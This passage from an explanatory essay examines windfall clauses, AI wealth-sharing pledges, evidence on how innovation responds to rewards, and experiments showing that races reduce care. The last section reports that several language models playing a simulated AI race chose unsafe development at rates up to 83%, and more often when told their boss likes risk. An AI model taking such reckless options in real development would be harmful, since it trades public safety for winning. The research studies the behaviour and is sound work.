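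But each company would like the others to sign while it stays out. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has joined, so that no company is bound alone. This condition also lets any one company block the clause by refusing to join.

The payoffs in the model suggest that a leader could achieve much of the safety gain by pledging alone. The leader's safety stays low because the follower wants to overtake it, and the leader's pledge makes losing less bad for the follower. If only the leader pledged half, its safety would rise to 0.40, compared with 0.45 if both companies did and 0.26 if only the follower did. A pledge by the leader alone helps only if the companies know which of them is leading.

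The model assumes that companies can't respond to the clause by spending less on research, that they all feel the same about the donations, and that nobody can earn a windfall without risking a disaster. Several objections to the clause concern these assumptions.

### Investment and the incentive to innovate

A company that promises to give away part of its profits offers investors less than a rival that doesn't. If investors move to the rival, the clause could help a company that cares less about the public take the lead. O'Keefe and colleagues call this a valid concern. They suggest that signatories could donate shares instead of cash, and rank new investors' claims ahead of the donations.

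Donating shares changes little by itself, since a company can sell shares to raise cash or use cash to buy them back. Exempting new investors would protect them but weaken the clause. If a company has 100 shares under a 50% pledge and then issues 300 exempt ones, the pledge covers only 12.5% of its profits. Requiring every competitor to sign is a better answer, though companies founded later could still undercut the signatories.

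The clause might also discourage invention. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that windfall profits are so unlikely that they add very little to a company's value today, and that a signatory always keeps at least half of each extra dollar before tax. The first point resembles the argument that permanent claims add little incentive because they pay so late, and it weakens once the windfall arrives. Suppose a company in the 20% bracket considers a project with a 16% pre-tax return. After a 21% corporate tax it keeps 12.6%, and the clause reduces that to 9.4% if the company can't deduct its donations. Investors who want 12% would fund the project only without the clause. A company that size would account for a noticeable part of the world economy, so the lost projects could matter.

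Their other reply is that less innovation might be acceptable when innovation harms people outside the company. This is more persuasive for transformative AI than for most inventions, because the harm could be catastrophic. But profit is a poor measure of harm. A company that spent years making its system safe would owe as much as an equally profitable one that took reckless risks and got lucky, so the clause is a clumsy substitute for liability or safety rules.

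### Who controls the donations

In 2023, Larks, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the clause could make racing worse. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* notes that a company's profits ordinarily go to its shareholders, and the chief executive personally gets only a small part. If the company has to donate its profits instead, the chief executive will probably decide who gets them. The chief executive couldn't spend the money on personal luxuries, but Larks thinks that very rich people with political interests would value control over it almost as much as having the money themselves.

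Suppose a chief executive owns 10% of a company that wins $1 trillion, so his share is $100 billion. A clause requiring the company to donate half its winnings would cut his share to $50 billion but let him direct $500 billion of donations. If he values control of a donated dollar at more than 10 cents, the clause makes winning more attractive to him. At 20 cents, winning is worth $150 billion to him. If coming second is still worth $20 billion, enmity rises from 0.8 to 0.87, and the leader's safety falls from 0.25 to 0.23.

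The clause also makes losing worse. Executives of rival companies usually own some shares in the winner through ordinary investment funds, and the clause reduces what those shares pay. It also gives a competitor whose politics they may detest a fortune to spend on his causes. In the terms of Bova and colleagues, the winner's donation enmity would be close to zero, while the loser's might be higher than its ordinary enmity.

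One commenter objected that the original report's sketches all send the money to a body that the company doesn't control. Larks replied that the criticism was about how companies seemed likely to carry out the promise. Larks knew of no company that had set up a legally binding trust, and expected management to have a lot of influence over any such trust. The same commenter suggested letting shareholders direct the donations in proportion to their holdings. Larks agreed that this would improve chief executives' incentives, but thought that for shareholders who already give to charity it might be the same as having no clause. Another commenter asked whether the board could supervise the donations. Larks thought a board would stop the worst abuses but leave most choices to management, because many technology companies have weak boards.

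Larks's remedy is for all companies to name the same beneficiaries in advance, for instance by promising equal cash payments to everyone. The donations would then be the same whoever won. This seems right, so whether the clause helps depends largely on the choice of recipient, which O'Keefe and colleagues left for later.

### Holding a powerful company to its promise

O'Keefe and colleagues think American courts would enforce the clause. A court should judge the directors' decision by what the promise was expected to cost when they made it, and shareholders would probably have only about three years to challenge it. The contract could cover subsidiaries, so a company couldn't hide profits in them. Nor could it escape the clause by selling the AI to a company that hadn't signed, because the sale price would count as profit.

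It is harder to see how anyone would enforce the clause against a company that earned several per cent of world output and had the best AI. Such a company might win every lawsuit, or bribe or threaten the people enforcing the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the company pay the recipients' legal fees and giving the recipients part ownership of, or access to, any AI that would help the company in court. They admit that these measures could not fully solve the problem.

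Bova and colleagues find that companies would rarely want to leave the clause in the middle of a race, because even a company that learns it is ahead usually prefers the safer race. But this doesn't cover a winner that waits until the race is over to leave. By then it has already benefited from the safer race, and in the example with a 50% pledge, keeping all the money is worth 1 to it, while honouring the promise is worth 0.9. This is the time inconsistency problem again, with the company rather than the government making the promise. If rivals expect the winner to break the promise, it won't make losing any less bad for them, and they will race as hard as before.

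Handing over shares beforehand would be safer than promising profits later. It would also answer a criticism from the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation. CIP's *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause does nothing until AI has already concentrated wealth to an extreme degree, and asks whether society could prevent that inequality instead. Anthropic, for example, made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, so it would have owed nothing under the clause even though its founders were already extremely rich on paper.

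### Pledges and public funds in 2026

The main plans of 2026 involve shares. In October, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. If each 50% rise is measured from the previous one, a tenfold rise could bring the fund to 15%.

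Because the share grows with the company, this pledge slightly narrows the gap between winning and losing. If only the leader in the race model pledged 15% and its rival had a donation enmity of 0.2, safety would rise from 0.25 to 0.28. But the fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Larks's objection applies. A rival has little reason to be consoled by donations whose recipients Anthropic will choose, although a ban on using the shares for lobbying or political giving rules out the use rivals might fear most. The extra shares also depend on the board's discretion, so the promise is weaker than a contract.

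Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share their wealth*, report that this kind of fund can disclose less and has more freedom than a charitable foundation, which has to spend at least 5% of its endowment. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, told them that the announcement was more an intention than an act. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, notes that the leading AI companies all say they exist to benefit humanity. A fixed number of shares is at least easier to check than a mission statement.

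Pollard and Grantham-Philips describe a broader proposal, made by OpenAI in April 2026, for a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI-driven growth across many companies and pay the returns directly to people. This would spread the gains whichever company won. It would do little to slow the race, because the fund would not make coming second any better for a company unless its leaders cared that the public received dividends.

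The most radical plan was a bill from US senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the proceeds into a public fund worth nearly $7 trillion (Cappelletti, 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI companies*). The fund would initially pay each American about $1,000 a year (McNeal, 2026, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*).

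As a reward scheme, the plan mostly redistributes gains, because a flat tax leaves enmity unchanged. It could still slow the race, because an independent commission would manage the fund and could block companies' decisions. The fund would own half of each competing American company, so it would gain little when one overtook another, and the commission would have less reason to let any of them hurry. But the fund would still gain if they beat foreign companies. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, also warns that the government would have a motive to make sure these companies never failed. It might then hesitate to impose a safety rule that halved the value of its own fund.

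President Trump has also hinted at a public "contribution" from AI companies, though *Trump hints at public ‘contribution’ from US AI firms, sparking speculation* (Chow, 2026) gives few details. The contribution's effect on racing would depend on whether companies with higher profits paid a higher percentage.

Competitors could narrow the gap more directly by sharing with each other. Suppose the winner of the $1 trillion paid half of it into a pool that both companies' investors divided equally. The winner's investors would get $750 billion and the runner-up's $450 billion. Enmity would fall to 0.4 and the leader's safety would rise to 0.5, even if nobody cared about charity. But the public would get none of the money. Larks lists investors in all the competing companies among the possible beneficiaries, but thinks that paying them would probably violate antitrust law.

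## Evidence on how strongly rewards draw out innovation

Taxing or sharing the winner's gains could harm society a little or a lot, depending on how much less people would build for a smaller reward. Anyone who takes a position on the builders' share therefore assumes something about this response, called the elasticity of innovation, usually without giving a number. Economists have tried to estimate it from patent reforms, drug trials and tax records, none of which closely resembles the race to build transformative AI.

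### Patent reforms

Before 1988, each Japanese patent covered a single main claim. An inventor whose new material worked with anything from 10% to 50% of some ingredient could protect only the exact percentage he had used, which left the other percentages open to rivals. In 1988, under American pressure, Japan began to let one patent cover many related claims.

In *Do stronger patents induce more innovation?* (2001), Sakakibara and Branstetter examined how 307 Japanese manufacturers responded to Japan's 1988 patent reform. The firms' research spending had been climbing since the early 1980s, but it dipped around the time of the reform. They did put more claims into each patent, which suggests they had noticed the new rules. But the patents they took out in the United States, where the rules had not changed, did not jump in number or quality. The reform also gave drug companies up to five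 more years of protection to make up for time lost in testing. The 26 drug companies in the sample did not increase their research by a statistically significant amount, though with so few firms a moderate increase would have been easy to miss.

One explanation, which managers suggested in interviews, is that people in the laboratory heard little about the patents because outside agents or a separate department handled them. This would not apply to the founder of an AI company, who would almost certainly notice a change in the value of his shares.

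Studies of many countries have also found little evidence that stronger patent protection increases innovation. According to Budish and colleagues, Yi Qian (2007) looked at 26 countries that passed laws on drug patents between 1978 and 2002 and found no measurable rise in domestic research. Lerner, in *The Empirical Impact of Intellectual Property Rights on Innovation*, studied 177 changes in patent policy across 60 countries over 150 years. He compared patent applications two years before and two years after each change, adjusting for the international trend. When a country strengthened protection, foreigners filed about 5,000 more applications a year there, while its own residents filed fewer. Those residents also filed about 100 fewer a year in Britain, where patent law stayed fairly constant.

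Lerner's figures mainly show that the expected increase failed to appear. They don't show that stronger patents discourage invention, because residents' applications in Britain fell by even more after changes that weakened protection or had mixed effects. Lerner adds that patent counts are a crude measure and that the benefits may take longer than a few years to arrive, partly because foreign companies may first hire away the best local researchers. Other historical research, reviewed in Moser's *Patents and Innovation in Economic History*, suggests that patents did discourage innovation when they were too broad or strong.

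Budish and colleagues give another reason to expect small effects in such studies. Companies invent for the world market, so one small country's patent law barely changes what an invention earns. If a country accounts for 2% of world sales and lengthens its patents from 17 years to 20, an inventor's protected sales rise by only about 0.35%, too little to draw much more innovation from even a very responsive firm.

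### The rush of 1995

The United States is a large enough market that changes to its patent terms could affect incentives to innovate. In June 1995, to comply with the TRIPS trade agreement, it replaced patents lasting 17 years from approval with patents lasting 20 years from application. An inventor gained a year of protection if approval took two years, but lost a year if it took four. Waiting times differed between fields, so economists could compare the fields that gained more with those that gained less.

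In *Did TRIPS Spur Innovation?*, Abrams (2009) found that an extra 114 days of protection was associated with about 21% more patents after the TRIPS change, weighting each patent by how often later patents cited it. Budish and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, a full extra year would bring 66% more. Abrams thought the effect "inordinately high" and suggested that inventors who stood to lose protection had hurried to file under the old law.

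Filing counts can overstate the effect of longer patents if inventors rush to file before the term changes. Suppose two fields normally file 100 applications a month each, and inventors in the field that will lose protection bring forward 20 applications from the month after the change. In that month, the two fields file 80 and 100, so longer patents appear to have raised filings by 25%, though nobody has invented anything extra. Abrams left out two months on either side of the change to avoid this problem, but conceded that the gap might be too short. Budish and colleagues add that a longer term gives firms more reason to patent research they have already done, which also increases filings without any new work.

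Bertolotti (2025), in *Patent Term, Innovation, and the Role of Technology Disclosure Externalities*, argues that a rush to patent began at the end of 1992, when American firms learned that patent terms were likely to change. From then on, patenting rose most in the fields with the greatest risk of shorter patents, and it stayed higher there for at least five years after the new rules took effect. Bertolotti argues that firms hurried to finish projects under the old rules, and that their early discoveries then helped other inventors. Firms more exposed to the risk also increased their research spending, so they were doing more than filing patent applications early. If this explanation is right, the increase in patenting does not show that cutting the reward increases invention.

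After adjusting for each field's recent history of patenting, Bertolotti estimates that one more year of protection increases innovation by 20.9%. Without that adjustment, longer protection appears to reduce innovation. If patenting stayed high in those fields for some unrelated reason, the adjusted figure could be badly wrong, although Bertolotti tested several alternatives and none of them changed the pattern. The estimate is also surprisingly large. It implies that making patents 1% longer increases innovation by 3.6%, and Abrams had already considered an elasticity of around three hard to believe.

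### Medicines

Budish, Roin and Williams studied differences in patent protection that arise without a change in the law. Drug companies almost always patent a drug before they test it on people, so a 20-year patent has 16 years left after four years of trials but only ten left after ten years. Trials of cancer drugs generally have to show that patients live longer, which takes less time when the cancer kills quickly. Companies put a disproportionate amount of research into treatments with short trials.

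If patents explain all of that difference, one more year of protection increases research by 7% to 24%. Budish and colleagues call this a very strong assumption, and companies might well prefer short trials anyway because they cost less or investors dislike waiting. Economists had studied the question for almost half a century by 2016, when Budish and colleagues concluded that there was still "essentially no credible empirical evidence" on the elasticity.

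Later studies of medicines add evidence, but their findings are mixed. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Patents, Data Exclusivity and the Development of New Drugs* describes research by Fabian Gaessler and Stefan Wagner on drugs that lost their patents during development. The companies then had to rely on data exclusivity, which for some years stops rivals from using the original trial results to get their own versions approved. Companies with less time free from competition were less likely to bring the drug to market. Gupta (2023) studied the extra protection that companies often get by holding several patents on one drug. These patents can delay cheap copies substantially, but Gupta found that the delays led to only minimal increases in new drug development.

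Both findings could be right. A company that loses protection halfway through development may abandon a drug because its sales would no longer cover the cost of the remaining trials. Extra years of protection at the end of a successful drug's life come so late that they hardly affect the decision to develop it.

Other studies measure how innovation responds to revenue rather than to years of protection. For American drug revenue, the long-run elasticity of innovation is typically between 0.25 and 1.5. If that elasticity stayed the same for large changes, halving expected revenue would reduce drug innovation by between 16% and 65%.

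This uncertainty has become politically important since the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 let the US government negotiate the prices of some drugs. INET's *The Inflation Reduction Act's Impact on Pharmaceutical Innovation* reports that models of such price cuts, which differed in method and source of funding, made widely different predictions. According to Brookings (2025), even the drug industry has given somewhat different assessments in different venues.

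Medicines may also be a poor guide to other industries. Sukhatme and Cramer (2019), in *Who Cares About Patents?*, used the 1995 reform to compare how much inventors in different industries valued a longer patent term, and found large differences. All these studies measure the effect of making a reward of roughly the usual size somewhat larger or smaller, so they can't show whether a founder who expects $100 billion would do less for $10 billion.

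### Very large personal rewards

Nordhaus later estimated, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), that innovators keep about 2.2% of the value of their innovations, based on data on American businesses from 1948 to 2001. Innovators captured about 7% of the value at first, and competition reduced that share by about 20% a year. Customers got most of the rest, largely through lower prices.

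The 2.2% figure can support either side. If innovators keep so little, they may be ignoring inventions that would be worth dozens of times more to everyone else than to them. But the figure also suggests that the United States had half a century of rapid progress while innovators kept a very small share. Neither point settles how strongly innovation responds to rewards, because 2.2% is an average over all innovations and the incentive argument is about the marginal ones. A small share can also be a very large sum. If transformative AI added $50 trillion a year to world output and its builders kept 2.2%, they would receive $1.1 trillion a year.

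Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues asked in *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?* (2019) whether high taxes on top incomes discourage people from becoming inventors. They linked patents to the tax records of 1.2 million American inventors and found that the top 1% of them earned more than 22% of the group's income. In their model of how people choose careers, top tax rates had little effect on whether people became inventors.

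A made-up example shows why. A student is considering becoming an inventor, which offers a 99% chance of earning $80,000 a year and a 1% chance of earning $10 million. A 50% tax on income above $1 million would cost her $4.5 million if she earned the $10 million, or $45,000 on average, which is a quarter of her expected income. But another dollar matters much less to most people once they are rich. If every doubling of income matters equally to her, the tax is only as discouraging as a 0.6% pay cut applied to both outcomes, which would take about $480 from the $80,000 salary. The tax also wouldn't deter a student who already knew she would earn the $10 million, because she would still earn far more by inventing than by doing anything else.

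Taxes also have no effect on people who never consider becoming inventors, and meeting inventors in childhood seems to strongly affect whether people consider it. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions about taxes are predictions from a model and lack direct evidence.

Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues found larger effects in *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* (2022). They followed American inventors from 1920 onwards as states changed their taxes on people and companies. Higher taxes reduced the number of patents and led inventors to move elsewhere, but did not lower the average quality of patents.

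The results differ partly because the researchers asked different questions. Bell and colleagues asked how a tax that applies only to very high incomes affects who becomes an inventor. Akcigit and colleagues studied people who were already inventors, and the taxes in their study also applied to more ordinary incomes and to company profits. A tax that doesn't change someone's choice of career might still lead them to work fewer evenings, or lead a company to close a laboratory.

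Inventors' moves also make a tax's effect on a state look larger than its effect on the country. If two states have 1,000 inventors each and 50 move from one to the other to avoid a tax, the gap between the states is about 10%, but the country still has 2,000 inventors. Akcigit and colleagues found that individual inventors also produced fewer patents, so moving explains only part of the effect. Similarly, a tax on AI builders in one country could drive them abroad even if the same tax everywhere would hardly affect how much they built.

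A small response could still matter a lot, as Charles Jones argues in *Taxing Top Incomes in a World of Ideas* (2022). A good idea raises the income of people who had no part in it, so they also lose if a tax discourages the person who would have had it. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which top earners receive 10. A 50% tax on top earners leaves everyone else with 95, made up of their own 90 and 5 from the tax. Raising the rate to 75% halves what top earners keep.

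| Elasticity of output to what top earners keep | Fall in output | What everyone else ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 97.5 |
| 0.02 | 1.4% | 96.2 |
| 0.05 | 3.4% | 94.2 |

The higher tax helps everyone else if the elasticity is 0.02 and hurts them if it is 0.05. The evidence on patents and taxes is far too imprecise to distinguish between those values.

Jones concludes that the best top tax rate is substantially lower than the standard calculation suggests. In extreme versions of his model it is negative, meaning the government should subsidize top earners. But he assumes that top earners produce the ideas and that the government can't reward the ideas more directly. It would have been hard, for instance, to design a research grant for the idea behind Amazon. The first assumption may fit AI's founders now, but it wouldn't once machines produced the ideas. The second already fits AI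 less well than online retail, because much of the cost of AI research is computing power, which a government can easily identify and pay for.

### What founders want

Several of AI's leading figures have described motives other than money, and some have given up money. OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no shares to offer recruits. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever received more than $1.9 million in 2016, but told the New York Times that he had turned down offers several times as large. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in the company and did the job because he loved it. Altman was already rich from other investments and Sutskever was still highly paid, but both did the work for much less than a vast share of the world's wealth.

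If Anthropic's seven co-founders honor their pledge to give away 80% of their stock, they will keep about $28 billion of their $142 billion, or $4 billion each on average. Founders who intend to do this are working for a fifth of the personal fortune they appear to be working for. An 80% tax would leave them just as rich, although they would lose the power to choose which causes got the money. But the pledge became public only in January 2026, when the founders were already billionaires on paper, so it is weak evidence of why they started the company in 2021.

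The founders can also give away their equity without losing their votes. Fortune reported in October 2026 that a single share, held through a company of the co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, although a separate trust elects a majority of the board. People who give away most of the money but keep control may care more about what happens to AI than about being rich. If so, control is a large part of their reward, and no study of patents or taxes measures how hard they would work without it.

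Money affects where researchers work. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers packages worth more than $100 million to leave rival laboratories, and several moved. But a move between laboratories adds much less to the world's AI research than to the new employer's. Very high pay may eventually persuade more students to enter the field, but machines may be doing much of the research by then.

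### What investors want

Most of the money for computers comes from investors, who usually have no particular wish to build AI if something else pays better, so founders' motives don't settle how strongly rewards draw out innovation.

OpenAI's history offers a rough test of whether investors need the prospect of unlimited returns. In 2019, it created a company that could take outside money but capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to OpenAI's nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and much more later, so capped returns were enough to attract a lot of money.

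OpenAI dropped the cap in October 2025, when it replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares. It had explained in December 2024, in *Why OpenAI's Structure Must Evolve to Advance Our Mission*, that investors required "conventional equity" to invest at the scale it needed. When the Japanese company SoftBank led an investment of up to $40 billion in 2025, part of SoftBank's money depended on OpenAI changing its structure.

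It is hard to know how much OpenAI would have raised if it had refused SoftBank's request for better terms. SoftBank had good reason to ask for them even if it would have invested without them, and uncapped rivals were competing for the same money. A cap on every AI company would not have put OpenAI at the same disadvantage, although investors could still have bought property or oil wells instead.

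Investors also have good reason to care more than founders about very large prizes. A fund can back 100 risky companies and divide the gains among thousands of people, so its tenth billion is worth almost as much as its first. The tax was only as discouraging to the student as a 0.6% pay cut, but it would take a quarter of the expected return from a fund that held many such gambles. Limiting investors' gains could therefore reduce how much AI gets built even if every founder would work for a modest salary.

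That supports good returns for investors more than it supports large stakes for founders. But investors often want founders to hold plenty of stock so that the founders care about the company's value. A founder who had given up most of his stock might put safety or fame ahead of the investors' profits, and investors might then put up less money, although the public might prefer that founder.

### Cohen's objection

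The philosopher G. A. Cohen questioned the incentive argument even where people do respond to rewards. In *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1992), he considered Britain's 1988 cut in the top rate of income tax from 60% to 40%. Supporters argued that talented people would produce more and that the poor would benefit.

Cohen asked how this argument would sound if talented people made it directly to the poor. They would be warning that higher taxes will make the poor worse off, when the reason is that they themselves will choose to work less. He compared them to a kidnapper who argues that children should be with their parents, that the parents won't get their child back unless they pay, and that the parents should therefore pay. The parents may have to accept the conclusion, but the kidnapper can hardly offer the argument as a justification, because he is the one who makes the second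 premise true.

Cohen's objection depends on the difference between people who can't do the work for less and people who won't. A scientist who has to pay for childcare before she can work evenings needs the money, whereas a founder who already has $1 billion and refuses to build AI for less than $100 billion could do it for less. Cohen accepted that people could ask for more pay for unusually unpleasant work and put their own interests first to some extent, but he thought this would justify much less inequality than incentive arguments are usually used to defend.

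The usual reply is that governments have to deal with people as they are. If the founder really will stay at home otherwise, the public has to pay him to get the AI, just as the parents may be right to pay the ransom. The founder also differs from the kidnapper because he isn't holding anything that belongs to someone else. People are normally free to choose their work, and few would want a government that could force them to do research. The philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice Cohen was criticizing, applied his principles to a society's main institutions, not to each person's choice of job.

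Cohen could accept much of this, since he thought it might be sensible to pay people even when the resulting inequality was unjust. But the reply helps AI's founders only if they would refuse to build for less. A founder who says he would do the work for love can't also say that society has to promise him a fortune to get it done. Investors have a better answer to Cohen, because many of them manage other people's savings. A pension fund manager who lent the fund's money to an AI company for no return would let down the people whose retirement depended on it.

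## Evidence on whether rewards for coming first make work less careful

Studies of patents and taxes measure how much people invent for a reward, but not how carefully they work. The race models predict that people take fewer precautions when winning is worth much more than losing. Nobody can run a controlled experiment on AI companies, so most of the evidence on that prediction comes from studies of biologists, racing drivers and volunteers playing games for small sums.

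### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, which helps other researchers understand diseases and design drugs. They usually keep results secret until publication, and many worry that another team will publish first. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used this field to test whether competition makes research worse. The field suits this test because scientists deposit almost every structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each one fits the experimental data.

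In their study, a project's potential is how much attention its result was likely to get. They estimated it by predicting how often other researchers would cite the result within three years, using facts that scientists knew beforehand, such as which organism and gene the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. To measure competition, they looked for cases where a second team had already submitted the same or nearly the same structure when the first team's became public. Their quality index combines the sharpness of the experimental data, the model's fit to data that the scientists had set aside for checking, and the share of unlikely bond angles. Scientists can't inflate these scores because the archive calculates or checks them.

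Hill and Stein compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures had about a 10% chance of being in a race, compared with 6% for the low-potential ones. Teams finished the high-potential structures more than two months sooner, and their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. A drop of that size would move a typical structure from the middle of the quality ranking into the bottom quarter. When the same lead scientist worked on both kinds of project, the quality gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations.

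Important proteins might be harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size made little difference, but size may not capture all of the difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural genomics groups, which are publicly funded to map as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups publish only about a fifth of their structures in journals, so they have little reason to race. The quality of their structures also fell as potential rose, but less steeply, and they spent slightly longer on the important proteins. Subtracting their decline from everyone else's leaves a drop of 0.4 standard deviations, which is the best estimate of competition's effect. It could be too low if the genomics groups also raced a little, or too high if they picked important proteins that were unusually easy.

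A survey experiment gives more direct evidence, though only about what people say they would do. Some structural biologists read that another team was almost certainly working on their project, and others read that probably nobody was. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. Their score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4% lower. Scientists may be reluctant to admit they would skip checks, but the answers suggest that people can work much faster while being only somewhat less careful. The full survey covered more than 8,000 researchers in ten fields, and the answers were broadly similar across them.

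Later teams eventually recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The work was wasteful, but it could replace bad structures with better ones. If a rushed AI system caused a catastrophe, there might be nobody left to build a better system.

### What second place is worth

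The biologists rush even though they lose less by coming second than they think. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examines 1,611 races in which both teams had finished their work before either result became public. The second team's paper received 21% fewer citations than the first team's, or 44% of the pair's total, while scientists in a survey expected 59% fewer. They also estimated a 27% chance that a rival would beat them between submission and publication, when the actual chance was about 3%.

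In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, such a mistake could make a leader much less careful. If scientists care only about citations and a failed project earns none, enmity is 0.21 on the true figures and 0.59 on the scientists' beliefs. A leader who was ahead by 0.1 would choose a safety level of 0.48 when enmity is 0.21, but 0.17 when it is 0.59. An agreement to share the gains from AI could fail in the same way if the companies expected second place to pay much less than it would.

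The evidence from biology also qualifies the argument that a flat tax can't slow a race. In the model Hill and Stein use to explain their results, the rewards for first and second place rise in the same proportion when a project is more important, which alone would not make anyone hurry. But the larger rewards attract more teams, so each scientist has more reason to fear a rival. By the same logic, a flat tax on AI profits could reduce the number of companies in the race, even if it didn't change how the remaining ones behaved. It would probably discourage new challengers more than companies that have already spent billions.

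These scientists compete mainly for recognition and careers. Their behaviour is therefore evidence that contests reduce care, but not that money in particular does.

### Racing drivers and contest experiments

In *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, Becker and Huselid (1992) found that racing drivers performed better but drove less safely as the gap in prize money between finishing places grew. Both effects peaked at the larger gaps. The drivers were risking their own lives, so personal danger doesn't necessarily cancel out the attraction of a bigger prize. The result may not apply to companies, though, because they have months to think and people who can object, while a driver decides alone in seconds.

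O'Roark, Wood and Demblowski found in *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style* (2012) that accidents also become more common when the American stock-car series NASCAR reaches its playoff. The increase was spread across drivers in and out of contention, although the researchers had expected it to depend on how close a driver was to the leader. A driver who takes a risk can wreck somebody else's car, which might explain the spread. The playoff offers money, a title and fame, so the extra accidents don't show which of these the drivers were chasing.

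In laboratory contests, experimenters can vary the prizes while keeping everything else the same. In theory, offering a single prize encourages contestants to take risks. Suppose ten people can each take a score of 50 or toss a coin for a score of 0 or 100, which also averages 50. If the other nine take the 50, the tenth has a one-in-ten chance of winning the tie-break by also taking it, but a one-in-two chance of winning by tossing the coin.

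In *Grind or Gamble*, Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2019) let people spend money on raising their average result or on making their results more variable. When the winner took everything, people spent substantial amounts on variability. A scheme with three prize levels limited this better, though not perfectly. This supports the idea that paying something for second place would make AI companies less willing to gamble, although the gambles in the experiment could hurt only the gambler.

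People may take more risk than is good for their own chances. In *No guts, no glory* (Eriksen and Kvaløy, 2015), the best strategy in every tournament was to take no risk at all. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10% of participants took no risk in the first rounds, and most of those who took risks went on to take more. Participants took less risk when there were fewer contestants, or when the experimenters stopped telling them what each round's winner had done. Seeing lucky winners might therefore lead people to think that taking risks improves their chances. The race models assume that builders calculate correctly, so they could underestimate how careless a real race would be.

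### People playing an AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a game much closer to the race models. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each pair played rival companies developing a technology.

In every round, each player chose between Safe, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned one unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned two. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the game ended, whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

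The winner, but not the losers, could also suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The table shows the average earnings, in units, of players who never change their choice in a game lasting the expected nine rounds. The last column shows what people did from the second round onwards.

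| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56% |

At the two higher risks, a pair does much better if both players always choose Safe. But a player who chooses Unsafe just once in nine rounds will beat a rival who never does. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that one choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, and it raises the player's average earnings from 59 to about 99.

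Fernández Domingos and Han planned before the experiment to compare the 60% and 90% groups, and found no difference. People who accepted more risk in a separate gambling task were no more likely to choose Unsafe. The 10% group, which they added later, was somewhat less careful than the other two.

When they looked for other patterns in the data, they found that players more often chose Unsafe when their rival had just done so. If both had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. The paper's title is stronger than this evidence. The effect of being behind narrowly passed the usual statistical test in one version of the analysis and failed it in another. Players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe were instead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again the further ahead they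 were. The influence of the rival's last choice also shrank by more than half in an analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, possibly because some pairs were reckless throughout.

The prize was always 100 units and every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether a larger prize or the presence of a competitor makes people less careful. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk. AI companies would share the harm from a catastrophe with everyone else, which gives them less reason to be careful than these players had. But people may be more careful when lives are at stake than when £2 is.

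### Language models playing the same game

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the game, each against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human figure of 56%, and three Gemini models from Google ranged from 73% to 83%.

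Each model usually kept to a narrow range of behaviour, while people varied widely. A computer program sorted the games into 11 common patterns, and people produced all of them. Claude Opus 5 produced only two, and in each, both players began by choosing Safe.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading and 33% when it was last, roughly as you would expect if fear of falling behind made players less careful. But when the instructions briefly described the company's boss as fond of risk, it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last, so the description had more effect than its position in the race.

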